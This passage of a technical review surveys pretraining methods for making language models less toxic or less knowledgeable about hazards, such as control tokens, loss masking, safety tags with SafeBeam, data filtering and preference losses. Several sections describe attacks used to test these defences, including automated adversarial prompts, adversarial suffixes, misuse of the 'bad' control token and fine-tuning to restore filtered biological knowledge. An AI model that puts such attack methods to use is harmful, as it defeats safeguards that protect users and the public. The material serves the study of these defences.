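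Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the results, so the drop in toxicity would be more convincing if a second classifier had confirmed it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* had avoided this problem by filtering with one classifier and evaluating with another. The problem is less serious for Python, where a style checker comes close to defining what counts as a violation.

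Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Scores on these tasks show how much useful knowledge the models learned, regardless of what they tend to write.

| Pretraining objective | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
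| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| No pretraining | 53.4 | 53.4 |

The differences in the last column are mostly small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The weighting may not be the main cause of reward-weighted regression's very poor results in the toxicity column. Both reward-weighted models in that column used batches of 1,024 examples, while the others used 64, so they made one sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text. The personal-information versions of these models used batches of 64 and scored about as well as the rest.

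Conditional training also scored slightly higher than ordinary training on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Unlikelihood training matched ordinary training on this test in the personal information experiments but had very low accuracy in the toxicity experiments.

Conditional training did well except on code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it did clearly worse than ordinary training and no better than filtering or either reward-weighted method. Only filtering matched ordinary training, and only when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The way the answers were generated may partly explain conditional training's poor result. In training, nearly every line of code had a control token before it, but the program that generated the test answers allowed no control tokens after the first, so the model had to write in an unfamiliar format.

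### Choosing the threshold and the weight

Korbak and colleagues tried several thresholds for conditional training and filtering, and chose between them by the toxicity (or other) score of the model's output and the model's divergence from GPT-3. A stricter filter removes more documents from training, whereas a stricter threshold for the "good" token keeps all the text but leaves fewer examples from which the model can learn what "good" text is like. With only 5% of sentences marked "good", the model evidently still learned enough grammar and general knowledge from the other 95%.

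Filtering gave much weaker results in Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, which appeared in the same month. The Nvidia team scored samples of about 2,000 tokens with Perspective API and replaced the 4.1% that scored 0.5 or more. Across four models, this reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic by an average of 17%. Removing about 8% of the samples, or somewhat more, worked better in a smaller test. One study's filter kept a quarter of all documents and the other's kept 96% of all samples, which would explain why filtering was a strong competitor in the first study and a weak one in the second.

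The unlikelihood loss needs a threshold and a training weight, α. The chosen α was 1 for toxicity and personal information but 0.01 for Python. A line of code that breaks a style rule still consists mostly of necessary tokens, so a strong penalty would make the model avoid valid code. At 0.01, the penalty had little effect on style.

On toxicity, a weight of 1 was probably too high for the strict threshold. Many harmless sentences counted as bad, so the penalty would also have suppressed words used in ordinary text. That could explain the poor LAMBADA result.

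### Prompts designed to provoke bad text

Low scores without a prompt say little about a user who is trying to get a bad reply. Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, another language model, look for prompts that would provoke each small model:

1. Start with a pool of adversarial prompts written by people.
2. Score each prompt by the average score of the small model's 512 replies to it.
3. Pick four prompts from the pool, favouring successful ones, and show them to InstructGPT as examples.
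4. Have InstructGPT write 20 new prompts, add them to the pool and repeat, for ten rounds in all.

Conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still had much lower average scores than ordinary models on toxicity and personal information, by up to a factor of ten. Unlikelihood was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information, where it was the only one of the five without a clear advantage over ordinary training. It is hard to tell how much of its success on toxicity comes from the weakness in predicting text shown by its LAMBADA result, since a model that is bad at continuing text will also be bad at continuing toxic text.

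Some individual prompts were very effective, which the averages do not show. For each model, the table gives the average score of the replies to the worst prompt that Korbak and colleagues list.

| Task | Ordinary training | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On toxicity, conditional training protected the model even in the worst case. On the other two tasks, its worst prompt produced a worse score than the ordinary model's worst prompt. This may be an artefact for Python, where the score includes the prompt, but not for personal information, where the score covers only the reply. The worst prompt for personal information was a list of made-up email addresses, which the model presumably extended. For all five methods, the average score was still rising after ten rounds, so a more persistent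 adversary would have raised it further.

The format of the training text suggests one reason. During these attacks, the program put the "good" token first and the hostile prompt after it. In training, an offensive sentence almost always had the "bad" token in front, so the label and the text now contradicted each other, and the model had rarely seen which of them to follow. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write the prediction of a model without labels as a sum over the kinds of text *f* that the context could belong to:

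P(next token | context) = Σ P(next token | context, *f*) × P(*f* | context)

The second factor depends entirely on the context, so whoever writes the context can shift the model from one kind of text to another. Supplying *f* as an input removes that factor, provided the model relies on *f*. Castillo and colleagues therefore process the labels in a separate network, which the text generator can read but not alter. They replace the two control tokens with 844 features of the upcoming text, each of which can be switched on, switched off or left unspecified. They also splice unrelated passages together in training, so that the labels predict the next passage better than the preceding text does. Their three-billion-parameter model withstood attacks that overcame control by prompts and by adjustments to internal activations in comparable open models.

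A user who can choose the control token doesn't need a clever prompt to get undesirable text. Korbak and colleagues confirmed on LessWrong that their models tend to write toxic text after the "bad" token. One reader suggested deleting that token from the model before release. This would stop casual misuse, though someone with a copy of the model could train a replacement token.

### Labels throughout, or only at the end

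To test whether starting early matters, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through training and used the labels for the rest. They tried all five objectives and tuned the learning rate and batch size for each. On every task, both versions did worse than the model that had used conditional training throughout. For personal information, the final scores were 0.0013 with labels from the start, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. The differences were larger under attack. It took ten rounds of adversarial prompts to bring the model with labels from the start to a score that a model with late labels reached after one.

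Korbak and colleagues suggest that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, and call this the "Fresh Start Hypothesis". They don't claim strong evidence for it. If it is right, the advantage of early labels could grow with scale, because larger models are more resistant to forgetting.

But the model with early labels also saw more of them, on all 3.32 billion tokens compared with 1.66 billion or about 330 million for the others. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the labels' timing from that of their number. Late conditional training is also at a disadvantage because the model has to learn two new tokens, which made it worse for roughly the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter run. On the other hand, even the shorter run was a tenth of all training, while developers at the time typically spent less than 2% on fine-tuning, so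 late labels should look better here than they would in practice.

The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of correcting a finished model. Korbak and colleagues tried a version of it but dropped it because it was not competitive with their other fine-tuning methods. Their experiment therefore shows that using labels early works better than using the same kind of labels late, but not how early labels compare with the strongest late method.

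### Larger models and partly labelled data

Korbak and colleagues said on LessWrong that they were not sure whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters. They noted that the toxicity of conditionally trained models was still falling when training ended, which is weak evidence that more scale would help.

Prabhumoye and colleagues' results are better evidence. They used plain sentences such as "This is a non-toxic post" instead of special tokens, and left about 65% of the samples unlabelled. A sample could be labelled toxic only if its toxicity score was at least 0.5, and non-toxic only if its score was below 0.1, so text labelled toxic probably was toxic. With a non-toxic label before the prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell by 61% on average in models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. It fell by 69.5% in a model with 8.3 billion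 parameters, whose accuracy on ordinary language tasks rose slightly. Here too, the researchers used the same scorer to label the data and judge the output.

The wording of the label made a surprising difference. In the smallest model, labels that gave toxicity as either 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the chance of toxic text by 36%, but labels that gave the exact score, such as 0.67, reduced it by only 7%. With exact scores, each label appears less often in training, and the model must learn that 0.01 and 0.03 mean nearly the same thing.

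Google used control tokens in PaLM 2, a commercial language model it released in May 2023. According to Synced (2023), the tokens let developers control toxicity when the model generates text. Korbak and colleagues cite PaLM 2 as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity with tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. *Dolma* (2024), which reviews how developers document their training data, reports that Google identified toxic text with Perspective API but did not publish the threshold, the length of the passages it scored, or enough detail about the tokens for anyone to repeat the work.

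Labels can also improve a model's abilities. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, putting one of five quality labels, from low to high, before each mathematics or code document. With a suitable label at generation, the model averaged 48.7 over a range of benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training, and scored 53.9 on the MATH benchmark, compared with 42.2. In a related experiment that continued training an existing model, the gain largely disappeared when the label was missing at generation.

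Labelling requires a modest amount of compute for models of this size. Cui and colleagues count six operations per parameter for each token in training and two in scoring. In Korbak and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the scorer was as large as the model, so labelling added about a third to the training compute. The same scorer would add around half a percent for a 7.5-billion-parameter model, and the developer can reuse the labels in every later training run.

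## Tags, masked losses and timing in recent pretraining

Conditional training still teaches a model to write toxic text. Wang and colleagues designed Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG) to let a model learn from such text without learning to write it. SLUNG keeps toxic passages in the training documents and changes only the loss on them.

### Two losses for toxic tokens

Each token *x*ᵢ has a label *l*ᵢ, which is 1 if the token is toxic and 0 if it isn't. The loss for a document is

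L = −Σ [(1 − *l*ᵢ) × log P(*x*ᵢ | earlier text) + *l*ᵢ × *f*(*x*ᵢ)]

SLUNG applies the ordinary language-modelling loss to harmless tokens and a separate term, *f*, to toxic ones. In the masked version, *f* is zero, so toxic tokens add nothing to the loss. In the unlikelihood version, *f* is log(1 − P(*x*ᵢ | earlier text)), which gives the usual unlikelihood penalty.

Suppose one forum user writes "The driver is a worthless idiot" and another replies "Please don't talk about him like that". With masking, the model isn't trained to predict the insult, but it can use the insult to predict the reply. The reply is much more likely after an insult than after a remark about the weather, so the model can lower its loss by recognising whether the earlier comment was insulting.

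Masking also makes some words slightly less likely, although it includes no penalty. The ordinary loss lowers the probability of every token that did not come next, and a word that occurs only in masked sentences never gets an offsetting increase. Most words in toxic sentences also occur in harmless ones, so this should mainly affect slurs and other words with few harmless uses.

Wang and colleagues tested both losses in their Reddit experiment, in which toxic documents made up about 5% of the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo 1B's training. A classifier scored each sentence of these documents from 0 to 1. Sentences scoring below 0.0001 contained 97 million tokens, those scoring above 0.99 contained 34 million, and the rest contained 81 million. The table shows how each version of the model handled these three groups.

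| Version | Harmless sentences | Uncertain sentences | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harmless Reddit text only | Imitate | Absent | Absent |
| Ordinary training | Imitate | Imitate | Imitate |
| Masked SLUNG | Imitate | No loss | No loss |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Imitate | Imitate | Penalise |

The unlikelihood version of SLUNG trains the model to imitate the uncertain sentences, because penalising them made the model slightly worse. Many of these sentences are probably harmless, and penalising harmless words does more damage than leaving them out of the loss. The two versions of SLUNG therefore differ both in their loss and in which sentences they treat as toxic.

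### Recognising toxicity without producing it

Wang and colleagues measured toxic output by having each model continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring the results with Perspective API. They measured recognition of toxicity by training a linear classifier on the vectors from each model's last layer, using 8,000 comments, and testing it on 2,000 more. The original OLMo 1B wrote the least toxic text but was worst at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxicity better than the model with ordinary training and wrote significantly less toxic text. A model can therefore learn to recognise toxic text without learning to imitate it. SLUNG kept its advantage after the researchers trained all the models to follow instructions.

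Perplexity on harmless Reddit text was higher with the unlikelihood penalty (17.91) than with masking (17.14), though both were better than the original model's 18.78. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty moved the model away from Reddit's style in general. The difference is modest, but the penalty applied to less than 1% of the training tokens, so a larger share of toxic text could widen it. On text from OLMo's usual training data, neither version of SLUNG made perplexity noticeably worse.

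In a smaller test, the researchers trained on 1 billion tokens and varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. More toxic text improved recognition with both ordinary training and masking, but toxic output rose much less with masking. Masking also worked better than unlikelihood with large amounts of toxic text. Each setting had only one training run.

Another experiment used TOFU, the collection of biographies of fictitious authors. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B on answers to questions about these authors and treated the authors' names as the undesirable tokens. They wanted the model to know facts about a person without writing the person's name. The names stood in for copyrighted material that a model should know about but not reproduce.

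| Training | Answers that include an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The original model often copied the name from the question. The masked model almost stopped doing so and began its answers with phrases such as "She is best known for", even though names were not penalised. This fits the one-sided push described above, because names were never prediction targets. Masking separated what the model knew from what it wrote, but it also reduced the number of fully correct answers by about a quarter compared with ordinary training.

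Bad text can do harm even when it is used only as context. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* describes an experiment with wrong words in the training text. When the wrong words were predictable, they did more damage as context for later predictions than as prediction targets, and masking their loss did not solve the problem. Flagging them worked better. The model still learned to predict the wrong words, but it could use the flags to recognise them as unreliable when making later predictions. A toxic comment differs from a wrong word because it does help predict the reply. Even so, the result suggests that a label can be more useful to a model as an input than as a reason to mask part of the loss.

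### A tag that doubles as a safety classifier

Maini and colleagues label each unsafe passage by inserting copies of a special token that means "potentially unsafe content" at random positions. The copies amount to 5% of the passage's length. Safe text never contains this token, which the model learns to predict with the ordinary language-modelling loss.

Because the positions are random, the best estimate of the tag's probability is roughly

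P(tag comes next | text) ≈ 0.05 × P(text is unsafe | text)

The language-modelling head therefore also works as a safety classifier, without the second head and second loss that Director needs. Maini and colleagues use its estimates in a decoding method called SafeBeam:

1. Take several partial replies and extend each one with its most probable next tokens.
2. For each extended reply, compute the probability that the tag would come next.
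3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the replies that are most probable overall, and repeat.

Suppose the candidates after "You are" are "worthless" (probability 0.60, tag probability 0.045), "pathetic" (0.30, 0.040), "late" (0.08, 0.002) and "kind" (0.02, 0.001). SafeBeam discards both insults and ranks "late" first.

SafeBeam always discards half of the candidates, so it can reject good wording in an innocent conversation and keep bad wording in a hostile one. Comparing candidates still works better here than a fixed limit on the tag's probability would. Unsafe training passages have a tag about every 20 tokens, so an ideal model would multiply the odds that a text is unsafe by 0.95 for every token without a tag, or by about 0.006 after 100 tokens. All the tag probabilities would become very small, but their order would stay the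 same.

The search is also slow. With ten partial replies and ten possible next tokens for each, the program must run the model on 100 candidates at every step, where ordinary beam search needs only ten. FUDGE was slow for the same reason.

### Rewritten data and tags

Besides using tags, Maini and colleagues changed the training data according to the safety scores from 0 to 5 described earlier. They used Llama 3.1-8B to rewrite text scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the dangers. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Text scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and gives reasons. They also turned these dialogues into articles for a further dataset, called "moral education".

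The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data, taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last step matters because earlier work had found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the final model complied with.

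| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Average on nine standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| As above, plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| As above, plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| As above, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| As above, plus tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% | – |

The whole method lowered the rate by 30.4 percentage points, of which 18.8 came from changes to the data and 11.6 from tags with SafeBeam. The data changes removed 48% of successful attacks, and tags with SafeBeam removed 58% of those that remained. The split might have been different if the researchers had added the tags first. The last row changes both the training text and the decoding method, so it doesn't show how much tags would help without SafeBeam.

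Tags at 5% of positions gave a lower attack success rate than tags at 3% or 10%. Maini and colleagues also tested a model that had tags only during instruction tuning, after standard pretraining. Its attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% for the model with tags from the start. They conclude that tags have to be part of pretraining. But standard pretraining appears to mean pretraining without the rewritten data. If so, late tags lowered the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, and early tags lowered it from 20.0% to about 8%. Early tags still did better, but most of the gap between 30% and 8% would come from the data.

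It is unclear whether a model should learn to predict the tag. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* keeps the tag in the context but masks the loss on it. The researchers compared models with and without this mask, otherwise identical, after fine-tuning both on risky advice. The model with the masked tag was markedly safer and slightly more capable, for reasons the researchers don't yet understand. Masking the tag would make SafeBeam useless, however, because the model would no longer learn the tag's probability.

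### When to introduce the safety data

Maini and colleagues used their safety data throughout pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether starting later would be better. They used the same data and model size, and trained each model on 600 billion tokens. One model had the safety data from the start. Two others began with only safe text and switched to the safety data after 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth had only safe text throughout.

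They then generated replies with top-k sampling and with SafeBeam. Top-k sampling ignores the tag and draws each token at random from the model's ten most probable choices. SafeBeam uses ten partial replies. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

| Test | Best start with top-k sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
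| After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Prompts with adversarial suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam depends on the tag's probability, and a model trained with the tag from the start learns to predict it over more of its training. The models' internal vectors support this explanation. A linear classifier using them separated safe from unsafe text most cleanly in the models with the earliest start, especially when their training data included tags.

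With top-k sampling, safety depends on what the model tends to write by itself, so a better estimate of the tag's probability doesn't help directly. Sam and colleagues hypothesise, but did not test, that a model first needs a general grasp of language and the world. If safety data comes too early, the model may learn shallow rules that later training easily removes. Neither explanation accounts for the last row, where suffixes optimised to make the model comply worked better on the SafeBeam model with the earliest start than on those that started at 20% or 60%.

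An earlier start also means more safety data. The model that switched at 20% trained with it for 480 billion tokens, and the one that switched at 60% for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues argue that the amount can't be the whole explanation because more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. But there could be a best amount, beyond which more refusals and rewritten text stop helping. To separate timing from amount, researchers would have to give every model the same number of safety tokens and vary only when those tokens appear.

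The top-k sampling results seem to conflict with those of Korbak and colleagues, who found that labels worked best when used from the start of training, but the early phase differed between the two experiments. Korbak and colleagues' late-label models began by imitating all the text, including the undesirable text, whereas Sam and colleagues' models began with safe text only. Both results are consistent with the idea that a model should not learn to imitate undesirable text early in training.

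Late safety training held up poorly under harmless fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues found that all their models appeared similarly safe after instruction tuning. Fine-tuning on GSM8K then nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of the model with standard pretraining, but raised the rate only slightly for the safety-pretrained models. In the timing study, some safety also survived this fine-tuning. With SafeBeam, the model with the earliest start kept the most. With top-k sampling, the models that started at 0% or 20% did better than those that started later or not at all.

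Adding safety data early did little harm to general ability. Average scores on seven benchmarks ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%. Most of the difference came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the model trained with safety data from the start scored 12.7% and the one trained only on safe text scored 6.0%. The rewritten text may have preserved facts that filtering removed.

Maini and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics found no loss. The timing study suggests that the decoding method may explain the difference. An earlier start slightly reduced refusals of ordinary requests with top-k sampling but slightly increased them with SafeBeam, although more of the answers the model did give with SafeBeam were helpful.

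### The case for including toxic text

In both sets of experiments, models trained only on safe text did worse than models also trained on rewritten harmful text. Everyone who wrote the timing study had also worked on the earlier paper, so its result does not independently confirm the earlier one. But Li and colleagues had reached a stronger conclusion in their 4chan experiment, where they added toxic text to the training data without rewriting, labelling or masking it.

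Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. It has to represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of *i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

Here *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are unit vectors. Entanglement is 0 if the concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity overlaps with an unrelated concept, steering the model away from toxicity also disturbs that concept. In a tiny network with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. They expected toxicity to behave the same way, and it was slightly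 easier to detect in the internal vectors of the OLMo-1B model trained with 4chan data.

They then applied two standard correction methods, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, to models whose training data had different shares of 4chan text. The table gives the toxicity scores.

| 4chan share | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
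| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

Toxic pretraining data made DPO much more effective but hardly changed the result of supervised fine-tuning. The best share of toxic data was between 10% and 15%, far more than most web text would contain. Li and colleagues advise developers to experiment to find the best share for their own models.

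The evidence from steering internal activations is more mixed than it appears from the headline figures. Stronger steering also makes a model worse at predicting text, so a fair comparison uses settings with similar language-modelling loss. Medium steering of the 10% model gave a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gave 2.88. At these settings, the 10% model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33).

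Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts that carried adversarial suffixes. Without steering, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time against both the clean model and the 10% model. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model, but with so few prompts, that difference could be due to chance.

### The case for filtering out knowledge

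O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different kind of text. They wanted an openly released model to lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main corpus. The looser one also used a classifier in the last 50 billion tokens to keep harmless documents that contained those terms.

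On multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to dangerous biology, where guessing would give 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the model trained with the looser filter scored 33.9%. The looser filter therefore removed about half of the score above chance. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the same two models scored 45.7% and 44.7%.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps could undo earlier methods of suppressing knowledge after pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps are not many for a determined attacker, but think that good training data would be hard to obtain. Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information in a prompt. A separate training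 method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text did help, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with such prompts.

O'Brien and colleagues explain the conflict with Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues by distinguishing knowledge from tendencies. A dangerous laboratory procedure depends on precise facts from a small number of documents, so a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily reconstruct it. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model that has learned ordinary English can do either, and filtering may only leave it less able to recognise when it is doing so.

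They tested this idea on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. These results fit the distinction, but the models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that much larger ones would behave the same way.

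### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, connect this dispute with loss masking. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared three ways of keeping medical knowledge out:

- Document filtering drops any document that a classifier labels as medical.
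- Loss masking treats medical tokens as masked SLUNG treats toxic ones.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Filtering single tokens also harmed knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents, because the model could still learn from the harmless parts of each document.

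Removing the tokens did not stop the models from recognising medical text. When Rathi and Radford trained the largest models to refuse medical questions, the model with token removal refused about twice as many as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The model with masked losses refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

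Rathi and Radford think a model can learn to refuse unfamiliar subjects because their vocabulary is unfamiliar. This wouldn't work for toxicity, since insults consist mostly of ordinary words. The filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who wanted a model to discuss one and refuse the other would need a different method.

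The two studies used loss masking for opposite purposes, but their results are compatible. Wang and colleagues masked toxic text so that a model could recognise it, while Rathi and Radford masked medical text so that a model would not learn medicine. In both cases, the model could still identify the masked material but was less able to produce it. Masking leaves more knowledge in the model than removing the tokens does. Restoring medical knowledge by fine-tuning took roughly four times as much text after token removal as after masking.

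*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a way to keep dangerous knowledge in the model but restrict access to it. During continued pretraining, a special token marks hazardous sentences. The model then learns to refuse hazardous questions unless the token is present. Without the token, accuracy on hazardous questions fell by more than 75%, while the model kept about 90% of its competence in neighbouring subjects. This suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls who can use the token. It offers little protection once the weights are public, the situation O'Brien and colleagues had in mind.

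### Larger models and current practice

None of these experiments settles what happens in the largest commercial models. The biggest models in the dispute over filtering had 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford's trend suggests that filtering out knowledge will work even better at larger scales, but no comparable trend exists for toxicity. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) provides indirect evidence that, with enough compute, large models can do best when low-quality text is not filtered out. Developers of large models may therefore have less need to filter for general ability, though the study did not test safety.

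Researchers still disagree about filtering for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says filtering is effective against some unwanted capabilities, but notes that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) argues that simply removing unsafe text leaves a model unable to handle unsafe inputs. Developers commonly combine filtering with later safety training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data, then trained a separate copy of the model for safety and transferred what it had learned into the final model.

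## Desirable and undesirable labels in preference optimisation

Pretraining relies on automatic labels, but later in training developers can afford to have people judge the model's own replies. The losses used at that stage closely resemble the joint loss, though most have no term for ordinary text.

### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

OpenAI kept the ordinary text when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

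1. Contractors wrote replies to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the replies they preferred.
3. The language model wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted it to earn higher scores.

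The third step made the model worse at several standard benchmarks, so the team added pretraining text to it. Training then maximised

average of [reward − β × log(P(reply) / P_start(reply))] + γ × average of log P(pretraining text)

P_start is the probability under the model from the first step, so the β term penalises drift from that model. The γ term is the language-modelling loss with its sign reversed. The expression is a joint loss in which a learned reward replaces the loss on labelled sequences, but here γ multiplies the ordinary-text term instead of the labelled one. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and β to 0.02. Rewards and log-probabilities have different scales, so the large γ doesn't mean that ordinary text dominated training.

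Director updates the network after each kind of batch, whereas the InstructGPT team added the two gradients before each update. They used eight pretraining examples for every reply, which doubled the training time. With four, the language-modelling loss often rose during training.

The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
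|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Adding pretraining text restored most of the performance lost in reinforcement learning, and contractors liked the replies about as much as before. It restored less when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP, for example, GPT-3 scored 27.5, but the score fell to 13.1 after reinforcement learning and was only 15.2 with pretraining text. Most of that drop had already happened in the imitation step, after which the score was 15.8.

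Adding pretraining text also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. The largest model gave true and informative answers to 75.2% of the questions without the added text and 68.9% with it. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52.4% and 28.5%. Web text repeats many misconceptions, so a model that keeps imitating it probably keeps learning them.

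### DPO and its pairs of replies

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the same trade-off between reward and drift. For a given reward *r*, the best model is

P(reply) = P_ref(reply) × exp(*r*/β) / Z

P_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model before this stage, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The same trade-off gives Director's decoding rule, with 1/β as the decoding weight. Solving for the reward gives

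*r* = β × log(P(reply) / P_ref(reply)) + β × log Z

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a developer compares two replies to the same prompt. DPO assumes that people prefer reply *w* to reply *l* with probability sigmoid(*r*_w − *r*_l). Its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L_DPO = −log sigmoid(β × log[P(*w*) / P_ref(*w*)] − β × log[P(*l*) / P_ref(*l*)])

The cancellation makes the method simple, but it only works if every training example has a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt.

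### KTO and single labelled replies

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss for single replies marked desirable or undesirable, such as those rated with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, rather than for pairs of replies. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

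For each reply, let *r* be log(P(reply) / P_ref(reply)), and let *z* be an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference model in general. The losses are

desirable reply: λ_D × [1 − sigmoid(β(*r* − *z*))]

undesirable reply: λ_U × [1 − sigmoid(β(*z* − *r*))]

To estimate *z*, the program pairs each prompt in a small batch with the reply to a different prompt, averages *r* over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero. If the model makes desirable replies more likely only by favouring their style whatever the prompt, *z* rises too and the loss hardly falls.

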